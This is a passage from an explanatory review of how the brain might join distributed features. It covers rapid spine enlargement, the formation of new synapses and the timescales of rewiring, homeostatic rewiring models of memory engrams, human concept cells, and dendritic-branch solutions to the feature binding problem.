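The proposal helps recover things that have already been joined, but it doesn't help much with deciding what to join during perception. The rule acts over a few seconds, during which the eyes may move a dozen times, so it could link a red ball with a dog that ran past afterwards. That would be useful for remembering the episode, in which the ball and the dog belong together, but it would make it harder to keep their colours separate.

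### Preventing spines from enlarging

*Rapid associative spine enlargement is required for cognitive function and stable wakefulness* (2026) notes that arousal and ongoing electrical activity don't explain how the cortex relates what it is processing to earlier context, and proposes that associative synaptic change makes this connection. A November 2025 preprint, *Blockade of associative spine enlargement impairs awake cortical function*, tested the same idea in mice.

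The researchers gave neurons in the cortex an engineered protein that, when switched on by a drug, inactivates Rac1, which spines need in order to enlarge. The neurons remained as excitable as before, and their NMDA receptors, which help trigger synaptic strengthening, still worked. Neurons in the visual cortex continued to respond normally to what the mice saw, but blocking enlargement in the motor cortex impaired the learning of movements.

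When the researchers blocked enlargement across large parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, the mice had trouble chasing a laser dot and starting to feed. They also sometimes stopped moving and entered a state that was neither ordinary waking nor sleep, with weaker gamma activity. Neurons fired as often as before, but the spikes of different neurons were less correlated. All these effects disappeared within about an hour.

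These results are good evidence that the waking cortex needs spines to enlarge for more than storing memories. The lower correlations also fit the idea that rapid strengthening normally holds cell assemblies together. However, correlations between neurons also change with arousal, so the drop may result from the abnormal state. Kasai writes that blocking enlargement prevents perception as well as wakefulness, but a mouse that has stopped moving would fail almost any test of perception, even one that doesn't require joining features. A test of binding would have to show that a mouse can still detect red, blue, squares and circles but confuses a red square and a blue circle with a blue square and a red circle.

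The time scale is also uncertain. The mice took an hour to recover, but that doesn't indicate how fast a spine changes. In the 2004 experiments that first showed associative enlargement, Kasai's group stimulated single spines repeatedly for about a minute. If spines in waking animals need anything close to a minute, they enlarge too slowly to join the features of an object seen in a single glance, though their enlargement could help to maintain a context or a task over minutes.

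### Where there is no synapse

All these mechanisms depend on existing synapses. In von der Malsburg's terms, *J* can't exceed *w*, and *w* is zero if no synapse connects the two neurons. Two feature neurons without a direct connection can still be joined through a third, as in the models by Manohar and colleagues and by Müller and colleagues, but the third neuron needs synapses with both.

Müller and colleagues' network manages this because it uses large groups of neurons. If the *truck* assembly has 70 neurons and each has a 10 per cent chance of connecting to a given neuron in the agent space, that neuron receives seven synapses from the assembly on average. By chance, about 87 of the 2,000 neurons there receive twelve or more, enough to form a new assembly. If the chance of a connection were 1 per cent, about half the neurons would receive no synapse from the assembly and only one or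 two would receive five or more, so there would be very few synapses on each neuron to strengthen.

If each feature had only one neuron, and each possible connection had a 10 per cent chance of existing, only one in 10,000 of Manohar's conjunction neurons would have synapses from all four neurons for an object's colour, shape, motion and place. Using many neurons for each feature would make suitable connections more likely, but most pairs of neurons in the cortex have no synapse between them, and the neurons for colour and motion are often in different areas. If a combination lacks suitable connections, the brain can't join its features by strengthening existing synapses, however quickly they change, and would have to grow a new synapse.

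## How does the brain rewire itself, and how quickly?

A new synapse can either strengthen an existing connection or create a new one. Two neurons are connected if at least one synapse leads from the first to the second, and connected neurons often share several. Suppose that neuron A has four synapses on neuron B and none on neuron C. The brain could increase A's effect on B by a quarter by making each synapse a quarter stronger, or by adding a fifth synapse of the same strength. A new synapse from A to C would instead create a new connection, allowing A to affect C directly.

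Bennett, Kirby and Finnerty (2018), in *Rewiring the connectome*, represent a circuit as points (neurons) joined by lines (connections). Adding synapses between neurons that are already connected thickens the line between them. A new connection adds a line, and may bring another neuron into the circuit. Strengthening synapses can't link two neurons that share none, so they need a new connection.

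### Watching synapses form

Researchers can follow spines in a living animal with two-photon microscopy, which uses a laser to make a few fluorescent neurons glow beneath the surface of the brain. They photograph a stretch of dendrite, then photograph the same stretch again days or months later. With this method, Trachtenberg (2002) showed that spines often appear and disappear in the adult cortex, although axons and dendrites neither grow nor retract. New sensory experience increased the turnover. Holtmaat, Wilbrecht and colleagues (2006), in *Experience-dependent and cell-type-specific spine growth in the neocortex*, found that most spines in the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers lasted for months, while a minority came and went over days.

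These images usually show only one side of the synapse, because the dendrite is fluorescent and the axon touching the new spine is not. The axon could belong to a neuron that already has several synapses on that dendrite or to one that had none. Counting spines therefore can't normally show whether a new spine strengthens an existing connection or connects two neurons for the first time.

A new spine may not have a synapse. Knott, Holtmaat and colleagues (2006), in *Spine growth precedes synapse formation in the adult neocortex in vivo*, imaged dendrites in adult mice for a month, then examined the same spines with an electron microscope, which can show synapses. Spines that had only just appeared often lacked one, while those that had lasted four days or more always had one. The new spines tended to touch boutons (the swellings on an axon that release its chemical signal) that already served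 other synapses, so a synapse can form without a new bouton. In some cases two new spines touched the same axon, so one may only have added to the connection the other made. But electron microscopy works only on dead tissue, and identifying an axon's neuron requires tracing the axon back to its cell body, often far outside the sample.

Paired recording tests directly whether two neurons are connected. Researchers put an electrode into each neuron, make one fire and check whether the other's voltage changes just afterwards. The test doesn't show how many synapses connect them. Researchers usually do it in slices of brain, so they can't test the same pair again a week later.

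### Minutes, hours and days

The earliest sign of a new synapse is often a filopodium, a thin protrusion that can develop into a spine. In *Rapid Dendritic Morphogenesis in CA1 Hippocampal Dendrites Induced by Synaptic Activity* (1999), Maletic-Savatic, Malinow and Svoboda stimulated dendrites in cultured slices of developing rat hippocampus with two one-second bursts of 100 pulses each. They saw no change after 3 minutes, clear growth after 20, and 145 per cent more filopodia after 40. Over half of the increase came from existing protrusions that had lengthened. Growth occurred only near the electrode, and the same number of pulses at a tenth of the rate produced none. Within an hour, 19 of 71 new filopodia had developed a bulbous head like a spine's.

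Spines can grow much faster in very young animals. Kwon and Sabatini (2011), in *Glutamate induces de novo growth of functional spines in developing cortex*, used a laser to release glutamate, the main excitatory signal in the cortex, beside dendrites in brain slices from mice 8 to 12 days old. A spine grew in up to half of the attempts, usually within a thousandth of a millimetre of the target, and its head took about six seconds to swell to nearly full size. In a related test, five of seven new spines responded to signals from other neurons within 30 minutes. Glutamate produced no spines in slices from mice 19 or 20 days old. Even the growth in the youngest mice is slow compared with eye movements, since the eyes move about eighteen times in six seconds.

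In live animals, the fastest rewiring for which there is good evidence occurs during learning. In *Rapid formation and selective stabilization of synapses for enduring motor memories*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2009) taught month-old mice to reach through a gap for a seed and imaged neurons in the motor cortex. Within an hour of the first session, 10.6 per cent of spines were new since the previous day, against 4.7 per cent in untrained mice. Mice that reached for a seed too far away to grasp grew no extra spines, so movement alone was not the cause. Mice that succeeded more often grew more spines. These spines were hours old at most, and Knott and colleagues' results suggest that many may not yet have had synapses.

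The mice then lost older spines faster than usual, and by day 16 the total was back at the level of untrained mice. Of the new spines that formed in the first four days, 42 per cent were still there on day 120 in trained mice, compared with 13.5 per cent in controls. The mice also kept the skill. When they practised it again as adults they grew no extra spines, but they did when they learned a different skill.

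Later work supports the early growth of spines more firmly than the pruning. *Presynaptic supervision of cortical spine dynamics in motor learning* (2022) reports that mice whose reaching improved more over four days also formed more spines. *Deficit in Motor Training-Induced Clustering, but Not Stabilization, of New Dendritic Spines* (2015) confirms the burst of new spines after one day, but in that experiment the trained half of the brain lost fewer old spines than the untrained half, and the differences had gone by day 8. The results may disagree because Xu and colleagues compared trained mice with untrained mice, rather than two halves of the same brains.

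None of this proves that learning depends on the new spines. Mice deprived of sleep after training keep fewer new spines and improve less at the skill, but Bennett and colleagues point out that sleep also affects synapses in other ways.

The effect of activity on synapse growth also depends on how long the activity lasts. Fauth, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring of adult neural networks*, review evidence that a brief burst of strong activity adds synapses, whereas activity that stays high for many hours removes them. When activity is blocked for more than eight hours, neurons often grow spines, as though replacing the missing input, though in some experiments they lose spines. Synapses on large spines are stronger and last longer, so strengthening a synapse also makes it more likely to survive. Nobody can yet predict where or when a particular synapse will form, and Fauth and colleagues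 conclude that researchers have to treat the process as partly random.

### Whole connections gained and lost

In *Rapid Bidirectional Reorganization of Cortical Microcircuits*, Albieri, Barnes and colleagues (2014) trimmed some whiskers daily on rats about a month old. They then looked for new connections by making paired recordings from pyramidal cells in the cortex that had lost its normal input. In rats with all their whiskers, they found 21 of the 553 connections they tested for (3.8 per cent). They found 16 of 133 (12 per cent) after two to four days of trimming, and 8 of 201 (4 per cent) after six to eight days. The average strength of a connection did not change.

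Brain scans of other rats showed a similar pattern. The region of cortex that responded to the remaining whiskers more than doubled in volume after three days of trimming, then shrank most of the way back by day seven. The new connections may therefore have helped neurons that had lost their usual input respond to neighboring whiskers.

This is the best evidence here that entire connections form and disappear within days, but Albieri and colleagues compared different rats rather than following the same pairs of neurons over time. Paired recording also detects only working synapses, so some of the extra connections could have been silent synapses that became active rather than new wiring.

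Inhibitory connections can change too. In *Experience-Dependent Rewiring of Specific Inhibitory Connections in Adult Neocortex* (2014), Kätzel and Miesenböck found that trimming adult mice's whiskers cut the inhibition rising from the deeper layers of the cortex to between 20 and 45 per cent of its former level. This was mainly because fewer neurons were connected, as the remaining connections kept their strength. The inhibition returned when the whiskers grew back. Inhibition from the upper layers was stable, which fits Albieri and colleagues' finding, also from those layers, that connections with one common type of inhibitory neuron did not change.

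All of these connections were local, but colour and motion neurons are often in different areas. Bennett and colleagues found little evidence that healthy adult brains grow new long-distance pathways. In one study, though, monkeys that learned to use tools seemed to grow new axons from higher visual areas to part of the parietal cortex. More often, an axon that already reaches a distant area changes its final branches, and so changes which neurons it contacts there. Rewiring could therefore join features across areas most easily where a pathway already connects those areas.

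### What rewiring adds

When a circuit learns by changing the strength of its synapses, its existing wiring limits what it can learn. Bennett and colleagues argue that this is why some patterns of activity are easier to learn than others, and that rewiring can remove the limit. Rewiring should help most where connections are sparse, as they are between pyramidal cells.

How far the brain can rewire itself without growing new branches depends on its number of potential synapses. These are places where an axon passes close enough to a dendrite, within about two thousandths of a millimetre, for a synapse to form. By anatomical estimates, between a ninth and a third of the potential synapses in the cortex are actual synapses. Almost any two neurons less than a few tenths of a millimetre apart could form a synapse without growing new branches, but only about one such pair in ten is connected.

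The choice of sites can itself store information. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses spread over 50,000 potential sites. The number of possible arrangements is the number of ways to choose 10,000 items from 50,000, and the information in one arrangement is the base-2 logarithm of that number:

log₂ C(50,000, 10,000) ≈ 50,000 × *H*(0.2) ≈ 50,000 × 0.722 ≈ 36,000 bits

Here *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty about whether a given site is occupied when a fraction *p* of the sites are. The result is about 3.6 bits per synapse. To store as much in strength alone, each synapse would need about twelve reliably distinguishable strengths. The figure would be 2.8 bits if a third of the sites were occupied, and 4.5 if a ninth were.

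This is an upper limit. It assumes that every site offers a different input, but one axon may pass the same neuron at several places, and neighbouring axons often carry similar signals. It also counts every possible arrangement, even if no learning process could find the useful ones.

#### Effectual connectivity

Knoblauch and Sommer (2016), in *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex*, measured the benefit differently, using effectual connectivity, the share of neuron pairs in a cell assembly that are linked by synapses. More generally, for a set of memories, it is the share of the required links that already exist. If the wiring is fixed and random, it equals the chance that any two neurons are connected, about 10 per cent within a small region of cortex.

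A simplified example shows why this limits memory. A network of 100,000 neurons, with one pair in ten connected, has to store many assemblies of 100 neurons each. Together, the assemblies require links between a tenth of all pairs, but with fixed wiring only a tenth of those links exist. When a cue activates half of one assembly, the network has to activate the other 50 neurons. Each of these receives input through strengthened synapses from an average of five cue neurons. A neuron outside the assembly receives such input from an average of only 0.5 cue neurons, but there are almost 100,000 of these outside neurons, and some will receive much more than the average by chance.

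No firing threshold works well. If a neuron needs three inputs to fire, about 45 of the 50 missing neurons fire, but so do about 1,400 that don't belong to the assembly. If it needs six, only about one wrong neuron fires, but only 19 of the right ones do. Larger assemblies would help, since each neuron would receive more input, but they would use up the available synapses sooner.

Suppose instead that the same number of synapses were placed where the assemblies needed them. Each missing neuron would receive 50 inputs and an outside neuron about five, so a threshold of 25 would separate them almost perfectly. In Knoblauch and Sommer's terms, the network would have an effectual connectivity of 100 per cent while its anatomical connectivity stayed at 10 per cent. It would recall its assemblies as though every neuron were connected to every other. But effectual connectivity can't exceed the share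 of required pairs that have a potential synapse, so an assembly spread across distant areas may never get close to 100 per cent.

In their model, unused synapses vanish and new ones form elsewhere at random, keeping the total constant. A synapse that happens to form where an assembly needs one becomes stable, so useful synapses accumulate. The model assumes a signal that marks which pairs of neurons need a link. Repeated activity could provide this signal, for instance if the sleeping brain replays the day's events, but the activity would have to recur until the right synapses formed.

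Random turnover alone would be a slow way to connect two particular neurons. If the neuron with 50,000 potential sites replaced 4.7 per cent of its 10,000 synapses a day, the rate in Xu and colleagues' untrained mice, it would grow 470 new ones among 40,000 empty sites. Each empty site would take 85 days on average to gain a synapse. A memory need not take that long to form, because an assembly doesn't need every link and activity may steer growth towards useful places, as it did in Kwon and Sabatini's slices.

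### Missing synapses and synapses of zero strength

Some modellers see no need for a separate theory of rewiring. A synapse of zero strength has the same effect as a missing one, so a model can include every possible synapse, set most of them to zero and let ordinary synaptic plasticity adjust their strengths. Fauth and colleagues cite this view as one reason modellers have paid so little attention to structural plasticity.

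They accept that the two networks behave alike at any one moment, at least approximately, but argue that this similarity need not last. Activity changes the strength of existing synapses quickly, while forming or removing synapses usually takes hours or days, so the two processes may serve different functions. Synapses also use energy, so the brain can't keep every possible connection in reserve.

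The objection holds for a network that has finished learning. In a network that is still learning, a synapse of zero strength can become strong as soon as its two neurons fire together. A missing synapse must first form, which requires an axon within reach of the dendrite, and then survive the days in which most new spines disappear. A model that starts with all its synapses in place at zero strength therefore leaves out the delay that matters most for binding.

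## Why has rewiring been proposed as a way of joining distributed features?

The case for rewiring comes mainly from research on memory. People can recognise a friend from a photograph, a written name or a voice on the telephone. Neurons in widely separated parts of the cortex process these inputs, yet each input brings the same person to mind. A group centred on the Technical University of Darmstadt has built a series of computer models in which new synapses join such neurons. In its latest model, the new synapses link them to concept cells.

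### Concept cells

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in a living person. Their main opportunity comes when surgeons implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and some of these patients volunteer for experiments. The electrodes often reach the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga's team reported neurons there that each responded to one person across many pictures. The best known responded to the actor Jennifer Aniston. According to *Implementing engrams from a machine learning perspective* (2023), neuroscientists had long discussed "grandmother cells", each devoted to one familiar person, without a clear scientific basis for them.

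Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, show how researchers look for concept cells. They showed patients 100 to 150 pictures, six times each, and selected up to twelve that made at least one neuron respond. They then tested the neurons with those pictures and with the written names of what the pictures showed. In 17 patients they recorded 1,415 units, each either a single neuron or a few whose signals the electrode could not separate. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the matching name. They counted only these 86 as concept cells.

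Each concept is probably represented by more than one neuron. The team recorded about 35 units per session out of the many millions in the region, so if each concept had only one neuron, they would almost never have found the one for any of the 150 pictures. *A computational framework for memory engrams* (Gastaldi and Gerstner, 2024) describes a code in which several cells represent each concept and each cell can help represent several concepts. A neuron that responds to one picture in a test may therefore also respond to things the test left out.

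According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, researchers have not found concept cells in other species, whose neurons seem to fire differently when the context changes. This makes the rewiring proposal hard to test, because the microscopy that shows spines appearing and disappearing requires an animal with fluorescent neurons.

### The argument for new synapses

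Czappa, Kaster and colleagues propose rewiring in *Rewiring the Human Brain*, a preprint of April 2026. A concept cell can fire in response to a photograph, a written name or a voice. The researchers argue that because these inputs activate different cortical cells, learning a concept must involve connecting those cells with the cells of the concept. The result is an engram, the physical trace of a memory in a set of neurons and their connections. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a picture or a name would activate part of the concept's cell assembly, which would then activate the rest. This process is called pattern completion.

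The link may end on concept cells only temporarily. Niediek and colleagues regard each of these cells as a pointer to a network in the cortex that holds what a person knows about the concept. They suggest that reactivating two pointers together gradually strengthens the connections between their cortical networks, until the memory no longer needs the hippocampus. The lasting link would then run between neurons in the cortex, which may still be far apart.

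Czappa and colleagues next argue that synapses between the relevant cells are unlikely to exist already, because the brain is sparsely connected. As a rough calculation, suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses, spread at random over the 16 billion or so neurons of the human cortex. Its chance of contacting any particular neuron is then about one in 1.6 million. If 1,000 cells respond to a face and 1,000 cells represent the person, there are a million pairs, with an average of 0.6 synapses among them in total. Strengthening existing synapses therefore could not reliably link the two groups.

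Cortical wiring isn't random, though. Long pathways already carry visual and auditory information towards the medial temporal lobe, so these cells are more likely to be connected than calculated. They could also affect one another indirectly. A neuron with 10,000 synapses could reach up to 100 million others in two steps, and a third step could cover the whole cortex. The brain could therefore strengthen a route through intermediate neurons, as in Müller and colleagues' model, where words and roles are linked through large groups of cells. This works only if the intermediate neurons are selective enough. If they also respond to hundreds of other faces, strengthening the route would link those faces to the same person.

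Czappa and colleagues conclude that lasting engrams plausibly depend on new synapses, because direct synapses are in short supply. They consider engrams that rely only on existing synapses "inefficient and volatile". Their conclusion concerns how a link lasts, so a faster process could still join the features at first. People can learn a stranger's name in seconds, before a new synapse would normally have formed, so something else must hold the face and the name together in the meantime.

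The preprint's abstract presents the model as an account of associative memory and does not mention the binding problem. Applying it to binding is a reasonable inference, since an engram that connects a face, a name and a voice joins features that the brain processes separately. This would be a form of learned binding, and it would come late in perception. Concept cells typically respond 300 to 400 milliseconds after a picture appears, which Niediek and colleagues take to mean that the person has already consciously recognised what the picture shows. If so, the links to concept cells can't be what first joins the parts of a face.

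### Regulating activity by growth

It isn't obvious how two distant groups of neurons would come to grow synapses on each other. The Darmstadt models use a homeostatic rule, which keeps each neuron's activity near a set level. A neuron that is too active loses excitatory synapses, and one that is not active enough gains them. Markus Butz and Arjen van Ooyen published the rule in 2013 to explain how the cortex reorganises after damage to the retina.

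Kaster, Czappa and colleagues (2024), in *Building a realistic, scalable memory model with independent engrams*, give the rule in full. Each spike raises the calcium level inside a neuron, and the level falls between spikes, so calcium indicates how fast the neuron has been firing. Calcium in turn controls the number of synaptic elements, which are the boutons on the neuron's axon and the spines on its dendrites. An element on one neuron can pair with a free element on another to form a synapse. If *z* is the number of elements of one kind, it changes at the rate

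d*z*/d*t* = *ν* [2 exp(−((*Ca* − *ξ*)/*ζ*)²) − 1]

with *ξ* = (*η* + *ε*)/2 and *ζ* = (*ε* − *η*)/(2√(ln 2)).

Here *Ca* is the calcium level, *ε* the target level, *η* the lowest level at which elements grow, and *ν* the fastest possible rate of growth. The growth curve is a hump that is zero at *η* and *ε* and peaks at *ν* halfway between them. The neuron withdraws elements when calcium is above the target, and also when it is below *η*, where the neuron is almost silent.

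Kaster and colleagues set the target calcium level at 0.7 for every neuron but used different minimum levels for growth, 0.4 for boutons and 0.1 for excitatory spines. A neuron whose calcium has dropped to 0.55 grows boutons at full speed. At 0.3 it withdraws boutons but grows spines at 85 per cent of full speed. A neuron deprived of most of its input therefore grows spines, which receive signals, before it grows boutons, which send them.

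### How an engram forms

Gallinaro, Gašparović and Rotter (2022) showed in *Homeostatic control of synaptic rewiring in recurrent networks* that this kind of regulation can store memories by itself, although Butz and van Ooyen did not design their rule for that purpose. Stimulating a group of neurons in such a model makes them fire fast, which raises their calcium above the target, and they lose synapses. When the stimulation stops, they receive less input than they did before it began, so their firing slows, their calcium drops below the target, and they start to grow new elements. Because they all do this at the same time, most of the free elements belong to other members of the group, and the neurons connect largely with one another. Their activity then returns to normal, but with a different set of connections.

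In this process, neurons become connected because they have free elements during the same period. No step compares the activity of two neurons, as a Hebbian rule would. Synapses in the model also have fixed strengths, so the memory consists entirely of which neurons connect to which.

Gallinaro and colleagues let any neuron connect with any other, regardless of distance. If they had stimulated several groups at once to store several memories, the groups would have merged into one engram. Kaster and colleagues avoided this by making nearby neurons more likely to connect. In their model, the chance that a free bouton pairs with a free spine is proportional to exp(−*d*²/*σ*²), where *d* is the distance between the two neurons and a larger *σ* allows longer connections.

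The researchers tested the model with a version of classical conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a bell because the bell has accompanied food. The network was a cube of 337,500 neurons, which they divided into 27 boxes. In each box they chose three groups of 333 excitatory neurons, one for the food, one for the bell and one as a control. Every neuron in the food group had a fixed connection to a readout neuron, whose firing represented the animal's response.

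The researchers first stimulated each group separately for two simulated seconds, which produced dense connections within the group. They then stimulated the food and bell groups together, and the control group alone 100 seconds later. After that, they switched off all rewiring and stimulated the bell groups one by one. Each readout neuron fired well above its usual rate when the bell group in its own box was active, but did not respond to the control group. Few connections produced this response, with each bell neuron receiving about one synapse from the food group.

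The result held in a network of 4,287,500 neurons with 343 boxes, where 341 readout neurons behaved as expected. Of the other two, one responded too briefly and the other also responded to the bell group of a different box. Recall also worked with a partial cue, as stimulating 45 per cent of a bell group, or 150 neurons, raised the readout neuron's firing significantly.

New memories gradually erase old ones, because each new memory removes synapses at random from the neurons it uses. Kaster and colleagues estimate that a fraction (1 − *q*)^*t* of a memory's synapses survives after *t* further memories, where *q* is the share of neurons that each memory uses multiplied by the share of their synapses that it replaces. If each memory used 666 of the 337,500 neurons and replaced three of the nine synapses on each, a memory would lose half its synapses after about 1,050 others. A larger network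 would keep memories longer.

Having only nine synapses per neuron is a serious limitation of the model. Cortical neurons have thousands, so the model exaggerates the shortage of connections that rewiring is meant to overcome. With so few synapses, one memory can also replace a large share of a neuron's input, which makes the loss and regrowth of synapses much more dramatic than in a real cell.

If the model is right, synapses should disappear before the engram forms, which experimenters can check. According to the University of Freiburg, Rotter's team regards this loss followed by regrowth as a "fingerprint" that strongly supports its model. The findings in the previous section fit the model less well. Mice learning to reach for a seed gained spines first and lost older ones later. In Fauth and colleagues' review, it took many hours of high activity to remove synapses, whereas the model's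 neurons start to lose them after two seconds. Two seconds in the simulation may stand for a much longer experience, but then the simulation would be a poor model of learning from a single encounter.

### Finding a distant target

In the 2024 model, each engram lay inside one box, but a face, a name and a voice involve brain areas many centimetres apart. Kaster and colleagues could link two boxes at opposite corners of the network, but only by increasing *σ* for every neuron. They compared this to a phase of learning in which the brain becomes more plastic. The result shows that the growth rule can work over long distances, but it doesn't explain how a real axon would reach the right target.

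Czappa and colleagues present their preprint as an answer to this question. Its simulations use connectomes, maps of the connections in a brain, from healthy people. The group had described such a simulation at a 2025 conference, in Czappa, Kaster and colleagues' *Homeostatic memory engrams in mesoscopic structural connectomes*. That simulation used scans of seven people, made with a form of magnetic resonance imaging that traces nerve fibres from the movement of water along them.

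The researchers first let each network rewire until every neuron was near its target activity. This preserved the distribution of axon lengths and some other general properties of the scanned network, but not the distribution of connections. The scanned networks had a few points with very many connections, while in the adjusted networks the number of connections per point clustered around an average. Losing the highly connected points is a drawback, because they may matter a great deal for joining distant regions.

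The researchers then chose a group of concept cells in the temporal lobe and two other groups scattered outside it, and stimulated the concept cells together with one of the other groups. The neurons lost and regrew synapses as in the earlier model, except that new long-distance synapses were more likely to form near established ones. An axon that already reaches the parietal lobe, for example, would be likely to form its new synapses close to its old ones. It would not have to find the right neuron in advance, because existing pathways would bring it to the right neighbourhood, where the neurons with free elements would be the ones that had just been active with it.

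An engram counted as successful if the readout neuron's firing rose by more than three standard deviations. In all seven brains, engrams formed in the inferior parietal lobule and the superior temporal lobe. Only four brains formed them in the fusiform gyrus, an area important for recognising faces. The scattered neurons did not represent faces or voices, so these results show where the model can grow links, not where the brain stores what people look like. The scans also show bundles of fibres rather than individual synapses, so the synapses have to come from the model.

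Using existing pathways makes the proposal more plausible, because healthy adult brains rarely seem to grow new long-distance ones. But it also means the rule cannot connect two regions if no axon from one reaches the other. Researchers have recently begun to test whether adults benefit from changes in their long-range wiring. Cruz Ochoa (2026), in *Rewiring of the adult hippocampal projectome improves memory*, described the question of whether axonal rewiring can improve cognition as entirely open, and reported an improvement in memory.

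### The percept–concept loop

If the new synapses run in both directions, concept cells can also activate the sensory cells linked to them. Czappa and colleagues use this to explain how one thought leads to another. Suppose someone thinks of a coworker with a deep voice. The coworker's concept cells activate the cortical cells for that voice. Some of those cells also activate the concept cells for an uncle who sounds similar, and the uncle comes to mind. Czappa and colleagues call this path from one concept through sensory features to another concept the percept–concept loop.

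Recordings in people support the idea that a concept can evoke a percept. Caltech's *Imagine That* describes work by Varun Wadia and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026, which found that many of the neurons active when a person looks at an object are also active when the person imagines it. Visual neurons can therefore be activated without input from the eyes. The finding doesn't show that concept cells activate them, or that the connections involved are new.

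The loop needs a limit, because almost everyone shares some features with hundreds of other people, and the network would be useless if thinking of one brown-haired person activated every other. A high threshold would help. If recall required 45 per cent of the linked cells to be active, as in Kaster and colleagues' model, the uncle would come to mind only if the two men shared nearly half of their sensory cells. But this would also exclude many ordinary associations, such as the one between two friends who look and sound nothing alike.

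Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues (2021), in *When shared concept cells support associations*, tested a different explanation, in which two related concepts share some of their concept cells. In their model, one concept did not reliably bring back the other if they shared too few cells, and the network could not recall either concept separately if they shared too many. Shared cells would explain the two friends better, because the overlap could reflect time spent together rather than similarity. The brain might use both mechanisms. But shared cells can link concepts without any new connection between the sensory areas, so associations alone are not evidence for the loop.

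### Evidence from human recordings

Any slow process that builds connections would benefit from repeated activity after the original experience. Niediek and colleagues looked for such activity during sleep. In the evening, patients learned a short story that linked 6 to 12 of the pictures that had made their neurons respond. They recalled it six times, slept, and recalled it again in the morning. The electrodes recorded throughout the night.

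During slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, hippocampal concept cells fired together more than comparison neurons with similar firing rates. The difference was clearest during ripples, brief bursts of very fast rhythmic activity in the hippocampus. During ripples, the average correlation was 0.18 between two concept cells and 0.04 for the comparison pairs, though there were only 13 pairs of concept cells. Niediek and colleagues also examined all pairs of hippocampal neurons that responded to one picture. Among the pairs with a clear peak in the timing of their spikes during slow-wave sleep, 87 per cent had a lag of under 25 milliseconds. Spikes that close together can change the strength of a synapse.

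It is less clear that the story caused this joint firing. Pairs that fired together most during recall also tended to do so in slow-wave sleep, with a correlation of 0.20 across about 110 pairs. But the corresponding correlation for the period before patients knew the story was 0.22. Niediek and colleagues report that this second correlation was not statistically significant, but it was based on only 53 pairs. Some of the neurons may have tended to fire together all along. The firing also did not follow the order of the story, since only 11 of 28 hippocampal pairs fired in the order their pictures had appeared.

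The recordings fit Hebbian strengthening better than the homeostatic rule, which does not depend on such short lags and requires a surge of activity followed by a drop. Hippocampal concept cells fired about 2.0 times a second in slow-wave sleep and 2.3 times when the patients were awake. These rates did not differ significantly, though averages over a night could hide short surges. Neurons at the target level in Kaster and colleagues' model fire much faster, about 70 times a second, so the model would need different settings for a direct comparison with these cells. The concept cells had also responded to their pictures and names before the patients learned the story, so the experiment could not show how a neuron acquires its concept.

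A second experiment, also in epilepsy patients, examined links between a thing and the situation in which it appears. According to the University of Bonn's *A mystery of episodic memory solved* (2026), Marcel Bausch, Florian Mormann and colleagues recorded more than 3,000 neurons while patients compared pairs of pictures. Each trial began with a question such as "Bigger?", so the same picture could appear with different questions. Some neurons responded to a particular picture, such as a biscuit, whatever the question, and others to a particular question whatever the picture. Very few did both, unlike in rodents, where single neurons often mix content with context.

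As the experiment went on, the firing of a content neuron began to predict the firing of a context neuron a few tens of milliseconds later. Both groups represented their information most reliably when the patients answered correctly. Bausch argues that keeping content and context separate lets the brain use one concept in many situations without a neuron for every combination. As with separate feature detectors in vision, this requires the brain to link the two groups.

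However, these links strengthened during a single experiment, faster than the new spines in adult mice acquired synapses, so a change in existing synapses is the more likely cause. In an earlier study, *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, patients had to remember relations that often changed from one trial to the next, and pairs of concept neurons fired in a reliable order on each trial. The researchers suggested that this ordered firing could store the relations by modifying synapses, without forming new ones. All these links lay within the medial temporal lobe and its surroundings. The case for new synapses is stronger for the long links between this region and the cortical cells for a face or a voice, but these experiments did not measure those links.

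## Could the placing of synapses on one neuron join features?

The effect of a new synapse can depend on where it forms on the receiving neuron, as well as on which neuron it comes from. Synapses close together on one dendritic branch can boost one another's effect in a way that synapses on different branches do not. If a branch responds strongly only when inputs for two features arrive together, it joins those features, and one neuron could join several pairs of features on different branches.

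### What a summing neuron cannot do

Researchers test this idea with the nonlinear feature binding problem. *Glutamate spillover drives robust all-or-none dendritic plateau potentials* (Trpevski, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which a neuron has inputs for two colours and two shapes, and one fruit appears at a time. The neuron should fire for a red strawberry or a yellow banana, but not for a yellow strawberry or a red banana.

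Suppose the neuron simply adds its inputs and fires when the total exceeds a threshold *θ*. If *r*, *y*, *s* and *b* are the strengths of the inputs for red, yellow, strawberry and banana, the task requires that

*r* + *s* > *θ*

*y* + *b* > *θ*

*y* + *s* ≤ *θ*

*r* + *b* ≤ *θ*

Adding the first two lines gives *r* + *y* + *s* + *b* > 2*θ*, and adding the last two gives *r* + *y* + *s* + *b* ≤ 2*θ*. These can't both be true, so no set of strengths works, even if some are negative (inhibitory). No amount of synaptic plasticity can make such a neuron do the task.

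A neuron that only adds its inputs can get three of the four fruits right. With *r* = *s* = 1, *y* = *b* = 0 and *θ* = 1.5, it fires only for the red strawberry. A score of 75 per cent is therefore no evidence that a neuron does more than add its inputs.

Three summing neurons could solve the task, with two that each detect one of the wanted fruits and a third that fires if either of them fires. The question is whether two branches of a single neuron can replace the first two neurons.

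### A branch for each fruit

The solution puts the synapses for red and strawberry on one branch and those for yellow and banana on another. If each feature activates ten synapses, the four fruits produce these patterns:

| Fruit | Active synapses on the red–strawberry branch | Active synapses on the yellow–banana branch | Neuron should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red strawberry | 20 | 0 | fire |
| Yellow banana | 0 | 20 | fire |
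| Yellow strawberry | 10 | 10 | stay silent |
| Red banana | 10 | 10 | stay silent |

Every fruit activates 20 synapses. The neuron can distinguish the fruits only if 20 active synapses on one branch have a much larger effect than 10 on each of two branches.

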